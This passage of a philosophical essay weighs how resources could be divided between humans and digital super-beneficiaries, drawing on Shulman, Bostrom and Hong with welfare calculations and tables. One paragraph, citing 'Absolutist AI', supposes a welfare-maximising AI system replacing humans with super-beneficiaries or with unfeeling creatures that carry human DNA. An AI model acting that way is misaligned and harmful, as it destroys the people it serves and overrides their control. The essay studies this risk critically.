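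The 99.99% figure holds if super-beneficiaries can use extra resources to create more of themselves. Their total welfare is then proportional to the resources they get, so giving up 0.01% of resources lowers it by 0.01%. That is still a lot in absolute terms. In the affectable universe, 0.01% of resources is two million galaxies, which could support about 10^43 emulated people at a time on Bostrom's assumptions. A total utilitarian who already controlled everything would have no reason to give that up. The case for C is that giving it up is a small loss compared with the risk of losing everything.

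The 90% is less certain, because it depends on what humans would do with the resources.

### Whether humans would get 90% of what they want

Suppose the number of humans and their lifespans are fixed, and A would give each person 10^k times their zero level. If welfare is logarithmic, each person's welfare is k × ln 10 under A and (k − 4) × ln 10 under C, so C provides (k − 4)/k of the maximum. The table compares this with 1 − c0/c, the welfare curve that has a ceiling.

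| Resources per person under A, in multiples of the zero level | Share of maximum welfare under C, logarithmic | Share of maximum welfare under C, with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 20% | 90% |
| 10^8 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 10^20 | 80% | almost 100% |
| 10^40 | 90% | almost 100% |

If ten billion people divided the 10^22 stars of the affectable universe equally, each would get a trillion stars. If Bostrom's ten billion biological humans per star all lived at the zero level, each share would be 10^22 times what one person needs to reach that level, and C would provide 82% of the maximum. If the calculation uses energy instead, and assumes that a person needs 1,000 watts to reach the zero level and that every star is as bright as the Sun, k is about 35.6 and C provides 89%. The same calculation gives 71% if humanity only ever has the Sun. So with logarithmic welfare, even the whole affectable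 universe isn't quite enough for C to provide 90%.

But the logarithm probably exaggerates how much people would mind having the smaller share. If C provides 82% of the maximum, someone who cares only about her expected welfare should be indifferent between C and a gamble with an 82% chance of A and an 18% chance of death. But she would own a hundred million stars under C, and hardly anyone in that position would accept an 18% risk of death to own a trillion.

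*Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance could reduce conflict, makes a similar point about money. Under logarithmic welfare, going from $100,000 a year to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. But most people who now live on $100,000 would care much more about the first increase. So 90% is a reasonable estimate for people choosing today, provided they only want to be richer.

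The essay adds that this applies to a single decision about a huge increase in wealth, but not necessarily to a series of smaller decisions. Someone who had already received $100 million might care a great deal about doubling it. C could therefore seem generous before the division and stingy afterwards. Forethought sees the same problem with the timing of a bargain. People who bargain now may get most of what they want from a few goods that quickly satisfy them. If they bargain when they are already very rich, only their less easily satisfied wishes are left.

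The comparison also assumes that total resources would be the same under A and C. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create much of the future's wealth. If humans could settle only the Milky Way without digital minds, 0.01% of the affectable universe would be two million times as much. C would then be better than A even for people who always want more. But if machines without welfare could do the same work, humans could keep everything for themselves without losing any of that wealth.

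### If humans can also multiply

If humans can turn resources into more humans, copies or years of life at a constant rate, C provides only 0.01% of what A would. Giving later years less weight raises this only slightly, to 0.11% with α = 0.74, the value Bostrom used for longer lives.

Even a very weak desire for more could make the small share unsatisfying. Suppose a person's welfare is ln(c/c0) plus a millionth of a billionth of c/c0, perhaps because she slightly likes the idea of having more copies of herself. At a thousand times the zero level, the extra term is far too small to notice. At 10^22 times the zero level, it adds ten million units while the logarithm adds only 51, so C would provide about 0.01% of the maximum. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives the general reason: very rich people quickly satisfy their other preferences, so any linear preference they have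 will determine most of their spending.

The table shows how much of A's value remains under C if each view in population ethics is applied to humans alone. It assumes logarithmic welfare within each year, ten billion existing people, and 10^22 times the zero level for each of them under A. The priority view adds up the square roots of lifetime welfare, the variable-value view uses K = 10 billion, and the average view has no background population. Where the copies column has two figures, the first applies if copies are new people, and the second if they are the same person as the original and their welfare counts as hers.

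| View, counting only humans | More births | More copies | Longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Critical-level | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Priority | 0.01% | 0.01% or 1% | 1% |
| Average | 82% | 82% or 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Variable-value | 80% | 80% or 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Person-affecting | 82% | 82% or 0.01% | 0.01% |

Humans remain easy to satisfy on the last three views if the only way to add lives is to create new people, because these views give little or no reason to create many. With a background population of 10^20 past animals whose average welfare was zero, the figure for births on the average view falls from 82% to about 63%. But if human lives can be extended using the same amount of resources for each added year, and every year counts equally, humans are not easy to satisfy on any view in the table.

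The first row shows total utilitarians losing almost everything under C, which is true only of those who ignore digital minds. The usual total view is impartial, so although it implies that more human lives would be better, it gives no reason to prefer them to equally good digital lives that use fewer resources. Someone who holds this view would give no extra weight to humans and would regard C as 99.99% as good as the best policy.

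People lose heavily under C if they want more human lives specifically, or want existing humans to live as long as possible. Someone might want humanity to fill the galaxies because she values human culture or wants a billion descendants. Under C, she gets one ten-thousandth of what she wants. If she cares only about the expected number of human lives, she should prefer fighting for A to accepting C whenever humans have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning.

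This makes compromise much harder. Forethought gives the example of a society where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. But Forethought expects much smaller gains from trade if both groups value resources linearly and don't discount the future. Each group then loses value in proportion to the galaxies it gives up, unless both can get what they want from the same galaxy.

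One solution is for humans to care at least slightly about digital minds. In Forethought's example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values her galaxy's resources a thousand times as much if they support simulations of herself as if they support flourishing lives that everyone values. Acting alone, each person chooses simulations. If they all agree to support flourishing lives instead, each gets a thousand times as much value, because she benefits from a million galaxies instead of one.

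If super-beneficiaries have the kind of lives that these people value, C would achieve almost the same result. Each person would lose nearly all her simulations but gain almost a million galaxies of flourishing lives. This gain doesn't restore diminishing returns, and it doesn't help people who care only about humans. It also makes C better than A only if humans under A would fail to cooperate, because humans who could cooperate would create the flourishing lives themselves.

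### What existing humans would get on the total view

Even if humans don't multiply, an impartial planner might give them far less than 0.01% of all resources. Suppose the number of humans is fixed and the planner can create as many digital minds as the resources allow. Welfare is logarithmic in resources for both, but a human has zero welfare with resources h, and a digital mind has zero welfare with a smaller amount, d.

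If the planner divides resources among digital minds in the best way, each consumes e·d and has a welfare of 1, so each unit of resources produces 1/(e·d) units of welfare. A human who consumes c gains about 1/c from one more unit. The planner should therefore give each human more resources until 1/c equals 1/(e·d), which happens when each human consumes e·d.

Each human gets 2.72 times what a digital mind needs to reach its own zero level, whether the planner has one planet or billions of galaxies, as long as she has enough for all the humans. In the earlier example, C would give each human 10^18 times the human zero level.

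The table sets the human zero level at $1,000 a year. The last column subtracts the one unit of welfare that digital minds lose when a human consumes e·d.

| Zero level of a digital mind | Consumption of each human | Welfare of each human | Change in total welfare from supporting a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $5,437 | 1.69 | +0.69 |
| $1,000 | $2,718 | 1 | 0 |
| $500 | $1,359 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
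| $368 | $1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| $8.33 | $23 | −3.79 | −4.79 |

If a digital mind's living costs are less than 1/e (about 37%) of a human's, humans end up below their zero level. The last row uses Shulman and Bostrom's example in which digital minds are 120 times cheaper to support than humans. The human figures in that row aren't realistic, since nobody could survive on $23 a year, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The last column shows that a planner who only wanted the largest total would prefer to support no humans once digital minds were cheaper.

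Shulman and Bostrom also write that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection to utilitarianism in 1974 with his "utility monster", a being that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. The calculation here doesn't require such a being, because many digital minds with ordinary lives are enough if each needs few resources.

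This affects how soon the problem could arise. Companies would have an obvious reason to make digital workers cheap. By contrast, some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would appear soon, because they thought building them would take further breakthroughs and serve little commercial purpose.

The calculation assumes that human and digital welfare can be measured on a common scale. If a unit of digital welfare were worth only 1/120 of a unit of human welfare, the planner would give each human in the last row $2,718 instead of $23. A mistake about the scale therefore matters as much as a mistake about living costs.

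It is hard to see how anyone could establish the right scale for comparing the welfare of different minds, at least if welfare consists of satisfied preferences. A mind's choices show how strongly it wants one thing compared with another, but multiplying the strength of all its preferences by 1,000 wouldn't change its choices. Shulman and Bostrom consider methods that give everyone's preferences equal influence, but these could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Weights based on bargaining power would come close to "might makes right". C has a practical advantage because people can agree to reserve 0.01% of resources for humans without agreeing on how to compare human and digital welfare.

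*Absolutist AI* (2023) applies the problem to AI systems trained to maximize well-being. Such a system might replace a hundred happy humans if the same resources could support a million super-beneficiaries who were ten times happier. Its developers could try to prevent this by training it to act as if some group of humans were more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. But the system might then treat human DNA as the source of humans' value, and replace humans with creatures that have human DNA but no feelings.

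The paper instead suggests giving the system a duty not to replace humans. The system could then treat enough super-beneficiaries as more valuable than humans and still not replace humans with them. This seems better than teaching it something false about welfare, but the duty protects humans without restoring diminishing returns. Total welfare would be lower than it could be, and the duty alone wouldn't determine how many resources humans should get.

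### Reserving a share for humans

A separate share similarly means that humans don't have to show that they use resources more efficiently than digital minds do. Shulman and Bostrom defend such a share as a way to hedge against moral error, respect different moral views and avoid conflict. They compare it to the common view that it is acceptable to protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly and disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

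They also take seriously the worry that this would be a form of racism. They suggest that if two beings have the same abilities and experiences, it shouldn't matter morally whether those beings run on neurons or silicon. One could reply that people may favour members of their own community, as countries do when they spend more on their citizens than on foreigners. But digital minds who worked as advisers or assistants might belong to the community more than humans on the other side of the world do.

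The best reply is probably that C only requires both sides to prefer a secure agreement to the risk of losing everything, and doesn't require anyone to think humans matter more. But this reply works only while humans have some bargaining power or digital minds want to honour the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold it. They recognise that designing minds to consent to an arrangement may be objectionable, since many people would object to engineering children's genes for the same purpose.

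Bostrom and Shulman also think there is a plausible case for giving every person at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and a weaker case for letting existing humanity control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A quadrillionth is about ten million stars. For ten billion people this adds up to 0.001% of all resources, a tenth of what C gives humans. Under the earlier assumptions, it would provide 77% of the maximum if welfare is logarithmic. A 10% share would provide 95%, but total utilitarians would lose a thousand times as much as under C, and people who want as many human lives as possible would still get only 10% of what they want.

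A share for humanity also wouldn't guarantee much for each human if the human population grew without limit. If it grew 1% a year, resources per person would fall from 10^18 times the zero level to the zero level in about 4,200 years. If humans became emulations and doubled their numbers every month, it would take about five years. In practice they would run out much sooner, because they couldn't reach most of the stars in that time. Giving each existing person her own share would avoid this problem for people who chose not to multiply.

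### Limiting reproduction and copying

Shulman and Bostrom use a universal basic income to show why existing institutions may not cope with digital minds. Suppose a government pays ten billion humans $20,000 a year each, and a trillion digital minds then become eligible for the same payment. If the budget stays at $200 trillion, everyone gets about $198 a year. That is well below the human zero level of $1,000, but almost 24 times the $8.33 zero level of a digital mind. Dividing the money according to need would be even worse for humans, because supporting a digital mind for a year would cost only as much as supporting a human for a few days.

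Everyone in this example is treated equally, so the problem comes from letting the number of claimants grow. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect societies would restrict reproduction, by requiring parents to deposit enough money to support their children or by issuing a limited number of permits. If people could make exact copies of themselves, the law might require them to share their vote with the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that since we would accept such rules for humans, it may be fair to apply them to digital minds.

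Requiring parents to pay for new minds protects the basic income, because those minds arrive with their own support. But it doesn't restore diminishing returns, since anyone with more resources can still pay for more minds. A fixed number of permits does restore them, because extra resources can then only make existing minds richer.

If population sizes are fixed, the total view also leaves humans much better off. Under logarithmic welfare, a planner should give everyone the same consumption, because another unit is worth 1/c to anyone who consumes c, whatever their zero level. If there are 9,999 digital minds for each human, humans together get 0.01% of resources. The division in C would then maximize total welfare as well as being a compromise.

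But total welfare would be far smaller than it could have been. Suppose ten billion humans and about 100 trillion digital minds shared the affectable universe, with living costs as in the earlier examples. They would all be extremely rich, but total welfare would be about 10^18 times as large if the planner could create as many digital minds as she liked. By total utilitarian standards, a permanent limit would therefore lose almost all the achievable value, whereas C would lose 0.01%.

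Both sides might accept a temporary limit on reproduction. Bostrom and Shulman think a universal safety net will require such limits in the short run, not only in the very long run, because digital minds can multiply so quickly. They also note that on total views, welfare counts equally whenever and wherever it occurs. Total utilitarians could accept strict limits near Earth for a few centuries if they could create large digital populations in distant galaxies later. Humans would still need a separate share once the limits ended.

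A more drastic option is never to create super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argues that humans have reason to oppose creating beings with stronger claims than their own. Someone with a person-affecting view could agree, because beings who never exist lose nothing. On the total view, never creating them would be one of the worst mistakes humanity could make. If digital minds could produce 120 times as much welfare from the same resources, humanity would give up more than 99% of the possible welfare.

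### Giving priority to humans as a group

In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a theory that counts only welfare but still opposes replacing humanity. He imagines replacing humans one at a time, each with ten super-beneficiaries who have 100 times as much welfare. On the total, average and priority views, every replacement makes the world better, so the best world has no humans left. The critical-level view gives the same result unless its threshold is far above the welfare of the super-beneficiaries. On a strict person-affecting view, the replacements make the world neither better nor worse.

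Hong's solution is to apply diminishing returns to groups. The value of an outcome is g(S) + g(H), where S is the total welfare of super-beneficiaries, H is the total welfare of humans, and g is a curve that flattens as a group's welfare grows. Human welfare counts for more when digital minds already have a lot. One of the examples he uses to support this is saving the last polar bears. Many people would oppose destroying the bears' habitat to build a shopping mall, even if shoppers gained more total welfare than the bears lost.

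The best division depends on how quickly g flattens. Hong assumes that each group's welfare is proportional to its resources. If g is a square root and super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humans should get about 0.1%. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, humans should get about 0.01%, which matches policy C only because of the particular numbers and curve chosen. If g is a logarithm, each group should get half. If g flattens even faster, as g(w) = −1/w does, humans should get 97% when super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient.

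This view restores diminishing returns to human numbers. With the square root, doubling the human population and its resources adds only 41% to the value of human welfare. But humans still aren't easy to satisfy by that standard, because C preserves only 1% of the value human welfare would have under A.

It can also give humanity very little protection. With the square root and a 10,000-fold difference in efficiency, C is only 0.005% better than B. A planner would therefore replace humanity if keeping it added even a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing all the digital minds. The logarithm makes wiping out humanity infinitely bad, but it also gives humans half of all resources, which cuts total welfare almost in half.

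Belonging to a large group also puts individual digital minds at a disadvantage. If they are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the square root leads to a division of resources at which one unit of human welfare counts for as much as 10,000 units of digital welfare. A small benefit to a rich human could then matter more than relieving a digital mind's severe suffering. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can be better than a large benefit to a worse-off one, if the better-off one belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. He thinks this is necessary to prevent needy digital minds from crowding out humans.

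The human share also depends on what counts as a group. If each individual is a group, Hong's view becomes an ordinary priority view, and if everyone belongs to one group, the reason to protect humans disappears. If digital minds form 99 groups instead of one, the human share falls from 50% to 1% with the logarithm, and from 0.01% to about 0.0001% with the square root and a 10,000-fold difference in efficiency. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in welfare, but doesn't offer a complete theory. Digital minds could differ from one another more than humans differ from cats, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, so treating them all as one group would be hard to justify.

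The formula might also seem to reward dividing people into groups. A single group with a total welfare of 1,000 has a value of 31.6, its square root, but two groups with 500 each have a combined value of 44.7. A tyrant could then improve the world by oppressing bald people until they form a separate group. To avoid this, Hong proposes that we can't rank outcomes that contain different groups. But then creating a new group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. For the same reason, a world with only humans is neither better nor worse than one that also contains super-beneficiaries, so there is no reason to create them. Once they exist, replacing humanity does make the world worse, because humanity is still one of the groups being compared.

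Hong also considers a small group of extremely happy royals and a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If the vast population has the larger total welfare, his view can imply that adding one moderately happy royal is better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the vast population. He suggests that measuring each group's welfare with a variable-value view might avoid this. But he is willing to accept the result, because humans might be in the royals' position compared with insects, or with a huge number of digital minds that have even less welfare than insects.
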